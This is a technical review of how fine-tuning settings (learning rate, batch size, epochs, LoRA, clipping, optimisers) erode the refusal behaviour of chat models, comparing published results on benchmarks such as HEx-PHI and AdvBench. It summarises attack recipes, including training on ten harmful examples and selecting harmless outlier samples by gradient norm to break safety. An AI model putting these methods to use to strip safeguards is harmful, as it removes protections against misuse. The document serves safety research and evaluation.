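# How learning rate, epochs and adapter choice affect the loss of safety behaviour when language models are fine-tuned

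## Fine-tuning settings and how safety loss is measured

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to improve it at one task or change its style. Before releasing a chat model, developers normally train it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Safety erosion is an increase in how often a model complies with harmful requests or gives harmful answers after fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content and is not intended to weaken safety.

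*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) drew attention to the problem. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers that an OpenAI model had written. They first removed 1,902 examples that touched on safety, then trained on the remaining 50,000 or so for one epoch at the officially recommended settings. The original model gave fully harmful answers to 0.3% of the 330 test prompts (one answer), and the fine-tuned model to 16.1% (53 answers). For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on the same data.

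Both models are long out of date, but the problem persists. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested 235 fine-tuned variants of Llama-3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma models and found that even harmless training changed safety, most steeply for Gemma and least for Llama-3. The cause is disputed. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that the damage often comes from poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. Judging that claim requires knowing what each setting does during training and what the percentages count.

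### One training step

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. During fine-tuning the model assigns a probability to each example answer, given the prompt, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is low when the model would probably have written the answer anyway. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. The simplest training rule subtracts a multiple of it:

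$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ on Alpaca, at which a gradient entry of 0.5 would lower the corresponding weight by 0.00001.

In practice most developers use a refinement of this rule, AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced and which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as the default in many frameworks. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) gives it in one line:

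$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{V}+\varepsilon} + \lambda W\right)$$

$M$ is a running average of each weight's recent gradients, and $V$ is a running average of their squares. Dividing $M$ by the square root of $V$ cancels the gradient's overall scale, so weights with consistently large gradients move by similar amounts to weights with tiny ones. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

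This makes the learning rate close to the distance a weight moves in one step, more so than under the simple rule. (At the first step, the fraction is almost exactly plus or minus one.) Weight decay pulls weights toward zero, not toward their values in the original model, so it does not hold the model to its original safety behaviour.

The learning rate a paper quotes is usually the peak, because most runs raise the rate during a short warmup and then lower it. In one experiment in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the rate peaks at $2\times10^{-5}$ after a warmup over the first 3% of training and then falls along a cosine curve. Two runs with the same quoted rate but different schedules can therefore change the weights by different amounts.

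### Batches, epochs and steps

A gradient computed from a single example is noisy, so training normally averages gradients over several examples before each weight update. The number of examples averaged is the batch size. When a large batch does not fit in memory, gradient accumulation gets the same result by summing gradients over several small batches before updating the weights. The safety-tuning run just described processes one example at a time and accumulates gradients over eight, for an effective batch size of 8.

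An epoch is one full pass through the training data. The number of weight updates, or steps, follows from the rest:

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 Alpaca examples for one epoch with a batch size of 128, which takes about 391 steps. With a batch size of 16, the same epoch would take 3,125 steps. A smaller batch makes each gradient noisier and increases the number of updates, while AdamW keeps each update at roughly the size of the learning rate. Kim and colleagues vary gradient accumulation and batch size as separate settings, but raising either one enlarges the effective batch, which makes gradients less noisy and reduces the number of updates per epoch.

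Over 391 steps at $2\times10^{-5}$, a single weight could move roughly 0.008 at most, and usually moves less because real gradients constantly change direction. The settings control the size and number of the updates, but their direction depends largely on the data. Even small movements can have a large effect. In a deliberate attack, Qi and colleagues trained the same Llama-2 model on ten explicitly harmful examples for five epochs, with a batch size of 10 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. After only five updates, the model's rate of fully harmful answers had risen to 50%.

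### Full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA

Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight of the model. It takes a lot of memory, because the optimiser stores running averages for each weight, and a lot of storage, because every customised copy is as large as the original. An adapter is a small set of trainable parameters added to a model whose own weights stay frozen, so it needs less of both. Among roughly 50,000 adapters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face whose configuration Taraghi and colleagues could read, about 96% used LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

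Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving a weight matrix $W$ untouched and adding the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where $r$ is the rank. The constant $\alpha$ scales their product. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins at the original model.

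The saving is easy to work out. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes, one adapted matrix needs $r$ times the sum of its input and output dimensions. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8:

$$8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$$

Full-parameter training of the same matrix adjusts $4096 \times 4096$, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains 0.4% of that.

LoRA does not necessarily change the model less than full fine-tuning does. The product $BA$ is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so all 16.8 million entries of the sum can shift, and nothing in the formula limits how far. The rank limits the number of independent directions the update can have, here 8 out of a possible 4,096. The size of the update depends on the training settings and on $\alpha$. Hu and colleagues remark that with the Adam optimiser, tuning $\alpha$ is roughly the same as tuning the learning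 rate. A LoRA learning rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives $\alpha$ and the rank.

### Test prompts and scoring

To measure safety, researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the bad answers. The lists differ in size and in what they cover.

| Test set | Harmful prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 30 requests in each of 11 categories, from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI |
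| AdvBench | 520 | Instructions to carry out harmful acts |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | Requests in 44 narrow risk categories |
| BeaverTails-Eval | 700 | Requests in 14 risk categories |
| XSTest | 200 | Unsafe requests, paired with 250 safe ones that resemble them |

Qi and colleagues built the 330-prompt set, later known as HEx-PHI, for their 2023 study. AdvBench and the usual measure, the attack success rate (ASR), both come from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering. ASR is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Benign fine-tuning involves no attack, despite the name, so here ASR measures how often the model answers harmful requests that are stated plainly.

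The easiest way to score an answer is to search it for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". An answer with none of them counts as a success for the attack. Keyword matching is fast and reproducible, but it ignores meaning. Qi and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that explained how to smuggle goods past airport security. Keyword matching classified the answer as safe because it contained the word "illegal".

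The alternative is a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully carries out the harmful request). Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers scoring 5. They also report the average score, which can make the harm look much milder. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its average rose only from 1.05 to 1.79, while its harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They also reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful and compared them with human ratings of 400 answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79.

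Measured safety loss depends heavily on the test. The same fine-tuned Llama-2 model scored 16.1% on the 330 prompts when judged by GPT-4 and 5.2% on AdvBench when judged by keywords. Both scores rose from near zero. Because the test matters this much, comparing scores across studies is risky, and comparisons within a single study are the most useful.

Refusing a dangerous request is also different from being harmless. A model can decline to help while explaining the risks, or it can answer in generalities that help nobody do harm. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers for compliance, using the judge model released with SORRY-Bench, and for harmfulness, using Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to classify unsafe content. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates.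 For the smallest model they tested, Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Over five epochs on Alpaca, its harmfulness fell while its compliance rose overall, so whether it became safer with more training depends on which measure a developer cares about.

### When a setting counts as a moderator

A setting such as the learning rate is a moderator if it changes how much the training data affect safety. Gentler settings can reduce the loss of safety only if the data cause some. Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of about 16% after training on Dolly, a set of some 15,000 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees. After training on a similarly sized sample of ORCA, another instruction dataset, the ASR was 0.0%, so there was no loss for gentler settings to reduce.

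An experiment can isolate the effect of one setting by changing only that setting and keeping the starting model and training data the same. Qi and colleagues did this for the learning rate, and the harmfulness rate roughly doubled when they raised it from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. Their comparison of LoRA with full-parameter training on Alpaca changed other settings too, because they followed the official recommendation for each method. The LoRA run used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a batch size of 16, while full-parameter training used $2\times10^{-5}$ and 128. The comparison therefore shows developers what to expect from the two default recipes, but not how much of the difference is due to the adapter.

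Experimenters sometimes cannot change one setting without changing another. With a fixed dataset, a smaller batch means either more steps or fewer epochs, so they have to choose which of the two to keep constant. The test conditions also have to stay the same. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's message) before and after fine-tuning, and had the model always choose its most likely next word so that chance had little effect on the answers.

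### Why utility belongs beside safety

A fine-tuning setting can preserve safety simply by limiting how much the model learns, as a learning rate of zero would. Any claim that a setting protects safety therefore also needs a measure of utility, either how well the model does the task it was tuned for or how well it follows instructions in general. Researchers often measure the latter with MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades answers to a set of questions from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues averaged the weights during training to keep the model close to its starting point. One strong version of this method cut the ASR on Dolly from 15.96% to 0.0%, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 3.29. They also gave runs with gentler settings extra epochs, so that a low ASR could not simply reflect a model that had learned less.

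MT-Bench is a poor measure of performance on a specific task, since a model can get worse at general conversation while improving at the task its developer wants. Vishnubhotla and colleagues prefer to measure accuracy on the task itself. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 46% to 68% in their most accurate version, while its harmfulness rate rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. With both measurements, a developer can weigh the gain in accuracy against the loss of safety.

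Task accuracy can mislead as well. The same team trained Qwen-3-4B on ARC, a multiple-choice science test with single-letter answers. Training raised accuracy from 78% to 87% and the harmfulness rate from 27% to 49%. But models trained this way often answered the safety prompts with a single letter too, and Llama Guard marked many of those letters as unsafe. A keyword matcher would also have misclassified them, because a single letter contains no apology. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model, so that incoherent output isn't mistaken for harmful output.

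## Learning rate and batch size

When the data stay the same, a lower learning rate or a larger batch usually reduces safety erosion. The reduction varies widely between studies, and some of it probably comes from training the model less.

### Eight runs on Alpaca

In the cleanest comparison, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch, using every combination of two learning rates and four batch sizes. The table gives the harmfulness rate on the 330 HEx-PHI prompts, which was 0.3% for the original model. The update counts are based on an assumed 50,000 training examples.

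| Batch size | Updates | Harmful answers at $2\times10^{-5}$ | Harmful answers at $5\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,125 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,563 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 781 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 391 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

The official recipe uses the lower learning rate and a batch size of 128. At the other extreme, the higher rate with a batch size of 16 almost tripled the harm.

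The learning rate had a stronger effect than the batch size. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the share of harmful answers at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the share by about half at the lower learning rate and by about a third at the higher one. That increase occurred below a batch size of 64. A batch size of 128 produced slightly more harmful answers than 64 did, with one more out of 330 at the lower learning rate and nine more at the higher one.

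Differences that small could easily be chance. With 330 prompts, sampling error alone is two to three percentage points either way, and Qi and colleagues give one figure per combination, without showing how much results vary across repeated runs. The doubling appears in all four rows and is far too large to be sampling error.

Qi and colleagues tested only two learning rates, which is enough to show the direction of the effect but not whether harm rises steadily or jumps at some threshold. They also give no utility scores for the eight models, so the safer ones may have learned less from Alpaca.

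### Bigger updates or more of them

Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 gives eight times as many updates per epoch. The gradient for each update has about 2.8 times as much random error, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

One simple explanation for the whole grid would be that harm depends on how far training can move the weights. Under AdamW, a weight whose gradients always point the same way moves a distance of roughly $\eta$ times the number of steps. If its gradients are pure noise, its movements mostly cancel, and the distance is typically only $\eta$ times the square root of the number of steps. Most weights should fall between the two. The next table sorts the eight runs by $\eta$ times the number of steps.

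| Learning rate | Batch size | $\eta \times \text{steps}$ | $\eta \times \sqrt{\text{steps}}$ | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 128 | 0.008 | 0.00040 | 16.1% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 64 | 0.016 | 0.00056 | 15.8% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 128 | 0.020 | 0.00099 | 34.2% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 32 | 0.031 | 0.00079 | 20.6% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 64 | 0.039 | 0.00140 | 31.5% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 16 | 0.063 | 0.00112 | 23.6% |
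| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 32 | 0.078 | 0.00198 | 37.9% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 16 | 0.156 | 0.00280 | 46.4% |

The number of harmful answers, shown in the last column of the table, rises and falls with the learning rate rather than rising steadily with the total step size. In the clearest case, the run with the lower learning rate and a batch size of 16 had three times the total step size of the run with the higher rate and a batch size of 128 (0.063 against 0.020), but it produced fewer harmful answers (78 against 113).

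The square-root version does better, but it also puts those two runs in the wrong order. Ordering them correctly would require raising the number of steps to a power below 0.44, since $8^{0.44}$ is about 2.5. In this grid, then, a few large updates did more damage than many small ones that could have moved the weights at least as far.

Qi and colleagues suggest that larger and less stable updates pull the model further from its safety training. A textbook case shows why the size of a single update might matter in its own right. Suppose the loss along one direction is a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, and $e$ is the distance from its lowest point. One step of the simple training rule gives

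$$e_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,e_t$$

The distance to the bottom shrinks with each step while $\eta\lambda$ is below 2, but above 2 each step overshoots by more than the last. Two runs with the same total step size can therefore behave differently, because only the one with the larger learning rate overshoots in the steep directions. AdamW rescales its gradients, which changes the threshold. Overshooting is only a candidate explanation for these eight runs, because nobody has checked whether it happened in them.

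The grid can't separate the effect of a smaller batch's extra updates from the effect of its extra noise. An experiment could separate them by varying the batch size while holding the number of updates fixed. Qi and colleagues trained for more epochs at a batch size of 128, which adds updates without adding noise, and the harm did not clearly increase. This hints that noise matters, but extra epochs also repeat the same examples, which has its own effects.

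### Searching for the best settings

Kim and colleagues tested more values of each setting, using separate sweeps. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with AdamW.

| Setting | Values for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Values for Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $1\times10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-5}$, $5\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-7}$, $2\times10^{-7}$, $2\times10^{-8}$ |
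| Batch size | 16, 64, 256 | 16, 32 |
| Gradient accumulation steps | 1, 5, 10, 20 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |

Kim and colleagues measured safety mainly by keyword matching on the 520 AdvBench prompts, supplemented by a GPT-4o judge that scored answers from 1 to 5. They measured utility with MT-Bench. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation were all associated with a lower attack success rate (ASR). On Llama-2, learning rate probably mattered most of the three, since the ASR axis reaches 60% in the learning rate plot, compared with 20% for batch size and 15% for accumulation. They interpret the pattern as the model staying inside its safety basin, the region of weights where its safety behaviour survives.

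The sweep on the smaller model is less informative at low learning rates. Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so an epoch with a batch size of 16 takes about 900 updates. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-8}$, five epochs could move a weight by roughly 0.00009 at most, while one epoch at the usual $2\times10^{-5}$ could move it by 0.018. A model trained at the lower rate can hardly differ from the original, so a low ASR would mean little.

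The headline result compares a default run with the best combination of settings they found for Llama-2:

| Training data | Settings | ASR (keywords) | Average judge score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default | 15.96% | 1.594 | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Best tuned | 4.62% | 1.338 | 4.89 |
| Alpaca | Default | 18.46% | 1.634 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best tuned | 8.08% | 1.340 | 4.67 |

On Dolly, the number of compliant answers fell from 83 to 24. This result came from a search over several settings, so it can't be attributed to any one of them.

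How impressive the fall is depends on the default. Kim and colleagues describe their default as the setting Qi and colleagues used, but only the learning rate matches, not the batch size. Kim and colleagues trained with eight examples on each of two GPUs, an effective batch size of 16, while the official recipe that Qi and colleagues followed uses 128. With that recipe, Qi and colleagues' Alpaca model scored 5.2% on the same 520 prompts, also by keyword matching. That is lower than the 8.08% Kim and colleagues reached on Alpaca after tuning their settings.

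Much of the improvement may therefore come from raising an unusually small default batch size. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams' prompts, keyword lists and schedules may differ. Batch size also may not explain the whole gap. Cutting it from 128 to 16 raised harm by half in Qi and colleagues' grid, but harm under the two teams' Alpaca defaults differs by a factor of more than three.

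Kim and colleagues present their result as cutting the ASR from the 16% reported in earlier work to under 5%. The earlier figure, 16.1%, was the share of a model's HEx-PHI answers that GPT-4 scored as fully harmful after the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca. Their own baseline is coincidentally similar, at 15.96%, but it is a keyword score on AdvBench after training on Dolly. The tuned model's 4.62% can be compared only with this baseline.

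Tuning helped the Dolly-trained Llama-2 models less on other safety tests. It lowered the rate of harmful responses from 8.6% to 5.0% on SafetyInstruct and from 57.5% to 48.9% on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to trick models. On RealToxicityPrompts, which tests for offensive continuations of a text, the rate rose slightly, from 5.7% to 6.4%. The tuned model scored lower on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, 74.8 against 80.5, so it had probably become a little more reluctant to answer legitimate requests. Tuning also reduced ASR for two models from other families, though neither got as low as 4.62%.

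The utility scores also need careful reading. Qi and colleagues note that the original Llama-2-7b-Chat scores 6.27 on the official MT-Bench leaderboard. Both of Kim and colleagues' Dolly models score well below that, although the comparison is rough because the judge was different. If training on Dolly lowers MT-Bench scores, a higher score after gentler training may mean only that the model stayed closer to the original, and it doesn't show that the model learned as much from Dolly. A held-out set of Dolly questions would have been a better check.

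### Gradient accumulation is mostly batch size again

Kim and colleagues treat gradient accumulation as a third setting, but it has almost the same effect as increasing the batch size. Apart from rounding, AdamW makes the same update as it would with one batch of the combined size. The update also differs slightly if the software averages the loss over the words in each small batch separately, because words in batches of short answers then count for slightly more.

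If the gradient accumulation runs kept the default batch size of 16, their effective batch sizes were 16, 80, 160 and 320, which is nearly the same range as the batch-size sweep (16, 64 and 256). The agreement between the two sweeps is reassuring, but it should be counted as a replication of one finding.

On Dolly, 20 accumulation steps cut the number of updates per epoch from 900 to 45. Kim and colleagues gave their gentler runs extra epochs, up to ten in all on Llama-2, which may have evened out the MT-Bench scores. But even ten epochs with 20 accumulation steps come to only 450 updates, half as many as the default run makes in one epoch, so the amount of training still differed.

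This overlap is convenient for developers because they can train with an effective batch size of 64 or 128 even on a single modest GPU.

### Where the effect levels off or reverses

A deliberately difficult case comes from Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, who searched harmless datasets for the examples that do most damage. They scored each example by

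$$\log\left(\lVert g \rVert^2 + 1\right) + \log\left(\text{answer length} + 1\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient that the example produces in the original model. A large gradient marks an example as unusual for that model. The length term stops the method from choosing only one-word answers. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples. Every example is harmless, but the selection is an attack, so this is a stress test and not benign fine-tuning in the ordinary sense.

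Fine-tuning on 100 selected Dolly examples raised the average HEx-PHI score from 1.18 to 3.71 out of 5, while 100 random examples raised it only to 1.21. When Guan and colleagues varied the learning rate on the selected examples, harm rose with the rate, then levelled off above $5\times10^{-5}$. They suggest a lower rate as a simple way to limit the damage.

The levelling-off may have occurred because most of the safety behaviour was already gone by then. Training on explicitly harmful examples gave an average of 3.55, no worse than training on the selected harmless ones, which is consistent with this explanation. A developer who tried only high learning rates could wrongly conclude that the learning rate makes no difference.

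Batch size had a less regular effect. Guan and colleagues tried batch sizes of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, and harm peaked between 10 and 20. Their usual run was five epochs on 100 examples, which gives 250 updates at a batch size of 2 but only about 15 at 40. The largest batch size may have allowed too few updates to do the full damage. The decline at the smallest batch sizes is harder to explain. Hundreds of noisy updates on so few examples may also have made the model worse at writing useful answers, and the judge gives its highest scores only to answers that fulfil the harmful request.

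Guan and colleagues tested a larger dataset, mixing 20 selected examples into a set of 2,000 from Dolly and training for one epoch at $2\times10^{-5}$. Smaller batches harmed safety substantially more, as in the Alpaca grid. The researchers warn that developers with limited hardware may therefore face greater risks, although gradient accumulation removes much of the need for small batches. So the evidence for using larger batches is decent for a single pass over thousands of examples, but much weaker for repeated passes over a hundred.

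A higher learning rate can make a model safer if the model was already unsafe. Guan and colleagues first made Llama-2 unsafe by training it on the 100 selected examples, then trained it for one epoch on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. The average harm score ended at 3.39 with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, 3.20 with $8\times10^{-6}$ and 2.78 with $2\times10^{-5}$. Clinical training without the first stage gave a score of 1.31. The learning rate seems to control how much new training overwrites earlier behaviour. That behaviour is usually refusal, but a developer who starts from somebody else's fine-tuned model may not know what behaviour a low learning rate will preserve.

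### Newer and larger models

Most of the detailed results come from Llama-2, a model from 2023. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several learning rates on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They also ranked training examples by risk, but used a different method. For each example, they calculated how one training step on it would change the weights. An example gets a high risk score if that change points towards a version of the model trained on harmful answers and away from a version trained to prefer safe ones.

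One study drew five sets of 1,000 Dolly examples, ranging from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a model on each with LoRA for ten epochs at a batch size of 8. Llama Guard 3 judged the models' answers to the harmful questions in CategoricalHarmfulQA. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the attack success rate (ASR) was 71.3% for the riskiest set, then 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.5% for the progressively safer sets. At $1\times10^{-5}$, the ASR for the riskiest set was only 13.9%.

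Learning rate acted as a moderator, changing the size of the data's effect but not which data were dangerous. The choice of data made a difference of 69 percentage points at the higher learning rate and at most 14 at the lower one. The ranking of the five sets stayed the same at every learning rate that Wang and colleagues tried.

Yet even at the lower learning rate, the riskiest examples did much more harm (13.9%) than the safest examples did at five times that rate (2.5%). Choosing safer data would therefore have helped a developer more here than lowering the learning rate. The experiment also lacks a utility score for each learning rate, so part of the improvement at the lower rate may again come from the model learning less.

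Wang and colleagues trained two larger Qwen3 models on risk-ranked Dolly sets at the same learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. After training on the riskiest set, the 14-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 55.1% and the 32-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 28.9%. A learning rate that severely damages an 8-billion-parameter model may do less damage to a larger one, or the ranking may fit the larger models less well because it was made using the smaller model. Those runs did not vary the learning rate, and the learning-rate sweeps by Qi, Kim, Guan, Wang and their colleagues all used models of eight billion parameters or fewer.

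Settings that preserve safety in one model may not do so in another, even one of similar size. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 20. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. At similar settings, Guan and colleagues found that 100 random Alpaca examples left Llama-2 about as safe as before, with an average score of 1.13. The two teams scored answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

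Taraghi and colleagues found that learning rate had no clear effect among the public fine-tuned variants they tested, but such models can differ in many other ways that might obscure an effect. Developers who use a hosted service may be unable to choose the learning rate. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, OpenAI let customers set only the number of epochs.

### Schedules, clipping and optimisers

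Qi, Kim, Guan, Wang and their colleagues varied the size of the learning rate but not its schedule, so their results don't show whether warmup or faster decay protects safety.

Decaying the learning rate to zero on a linear or cosine schedule halves its average relative to a constant peak rate. Kim and colleagues used a schedule that repeatedly multiplies the rate by 0.85. If it does so once per epoch, a ten-epoch run ends at 23% of its starting rate, and its total step size equals that of about 5.4 epochs at the full rate. Total step size did not predict how the results ranked in the Alpaca grid, so a high peak with fast decay may not be as safe as a steady low rate with the same average.

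Warmup should matter less in very short runs. The 100-example runs by Guo and colleagues had 25 updates, so a warmup over 3% of training would have lasted less than one update.

There is more evidence on gradient clipping, which scales a gradient down whenever its overall length exceeds a set limit. This stops a few extreme batches from dominating AdamW's running averages. In one comparison on Llama-2 and Dolly, Kim and colleagues found that clipping lowered the AdvBench ASR from 15.96% to 9.62%, about half the improvement from their full search. It also had similar side effects, with the score on harmless WildJailbreak prompts falling from 80.5 to 73.3.

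Guo and colleagues tested a bigger change to the training rule, adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). At each step, this method first looks for a small change $\epsilon$ to the weights that would raise the loss as much as possible. It calculates the gradient at that worse point and applies it to the actual weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t + \epsilon_t)$$

The method aims to steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights do little harm. "Adaptive" means that larger weights get larger trial changes. Guo and colleagues trained on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples and averaged the results of two runs with different random seeds. They used GPT-4o mini to classify answers as safe or unsafe.

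| Model | Before training | 100 examples, ordinary | 100 examples, ASAM | 5,000 examples, ordinary | 5,000 examples, ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 63.3% | 71.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 32.7% | 57.9% | 60.3% |

When the models were fine-tuned on 100 examples, ASAM halved the damage to Qwen but helped Llama only a little. With 5,000 examples, it barely helped Llama and made Qwen slightly worse. The benefit lasted better in versions of the two models that Guo and colleagues had first trained on 10,000 extra safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama version had an ASR of 49.4% with ASAM and 67.6% without it, and the Qwen version had 34.2% with ASAM and 57.6% without it.

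The comparison changes the batch size as well as the method: the ASAM runs used a batch size of 10 and the ordinary runs used 20, so the ASAM runs made twice as many updates. If smaller batches do more harm, the test understates how well ASAM works, but with only 100 examples the direction of that bias is uncertain.

Both methods also used harsh settings. After 5,000 examples, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%, fell from 68.6% to 28.0% with ordinary training and to 35.9% with ASAM. A developer would probably reject either model before testing its safety, so results from such runs may not apply to the milder settings a careful developer would choose.

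Other recent work compares AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it has similar strength in every direction. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full-parameter fine-tuning best balances learning and forgetting when it uses the same optimiser as pretraining. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) only partly supports this. In models of 60 million parameters trained on school mathematics, AdamW was consistently better for those pretrained with AdamW, but neither optimiser was consistently better for those pretrained with Muon.

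In these two studies, forgetting means losing knowledge from pretraining, but a chat model learns most of its refusals later. The same optimiser might preserve both the knowledge and the refusals, but this would need to be tested with harmful prompts.

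## Number of epochs

On large harmless datasets, most of the safety loss appears within the first epoch or two. Further epochs usually add little, and in several experiments harm fell as training continued.

### Why more epochs might do more harm

Training on Alpaca for five epochs instead of one, at a batch size of 128, increases the number of updates from 391 to 1,953. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, the furthest a single weight could move increases from 0.008 to 0.039. Harmless instruction data rarely contain refusals, so they do little to restore the model's earlier caution. If safety declines as the weights move, a longer run should reduce it further.

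However, the loss of safety behaviour may slow in later epochs. By the second epoch, the model already gives a high probability to many of the training answers, so their gradients are smaller and point in less consistent directions. AdamW scales small gradients back up, but steps in conflicting directions mostly cancel.

The learning rate usually falls during a run. With linear decay and no warmup, it averages 90% of its peak in the first epoch of a five-epoch run and 10% in the last, while in a one-epoch run it averages 50%. A model saved after the first epoch of a long run therefore differs from one trained for a single epoch. Experiments that compare models saved at different epochs of the same run mix the effect of repeating the data with the effect of the learning rate schedule.

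### Alpaca for one, three and five epochs

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca for different numbers of epochs. The table gives the share of fully harmful answers on the 330 HEx-PHI prompts, with the average harm score out of 5 in brackets.

| Model | Before training | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% (1.29) | 31.8% (2.47) | 27.3% (2.20) | 23.0% (2.03) |
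| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% (1.05) | 16.1% (1.79) | 16.7% (1.79) | 13.0% (1.65) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 105 fully harmful answers after one epoch and 76 after five. That fall is about 2.5 times the standard error for samples of this size, so it probably isn't due to the choice of prompts, although a second training run might have given a different result. The differences between Llama-2's counts (53, 55 and 43) are small enough to be chance. Both models remained far less safe than before training, but neither was more harmful after five epochs than after one.

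Updates did more harm when the batch size was smaller. After one epoch at a batch size of 32 (1,563 updates), 20.6% of Llama-2's answers were harmful, compared with 13.0% after five epochs at a batch size of 128 (1,953 updates).

Qi and colleagues guess that the models fitted their training data too closely (overfitting) and so got worse at many things, including answering harmful requests. There is some evidence of lost ability, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's MT-Bench score fell from 8.00 to 6.68 after one epoch on Alpaca. But they give no MT-Bench scores for three or five epochs, so it's unclear whether ability kept falling as the models became less harmful. They also report that their fine-tuned models could still write high-quality harmful answers, which counts against a general collapse in ability.

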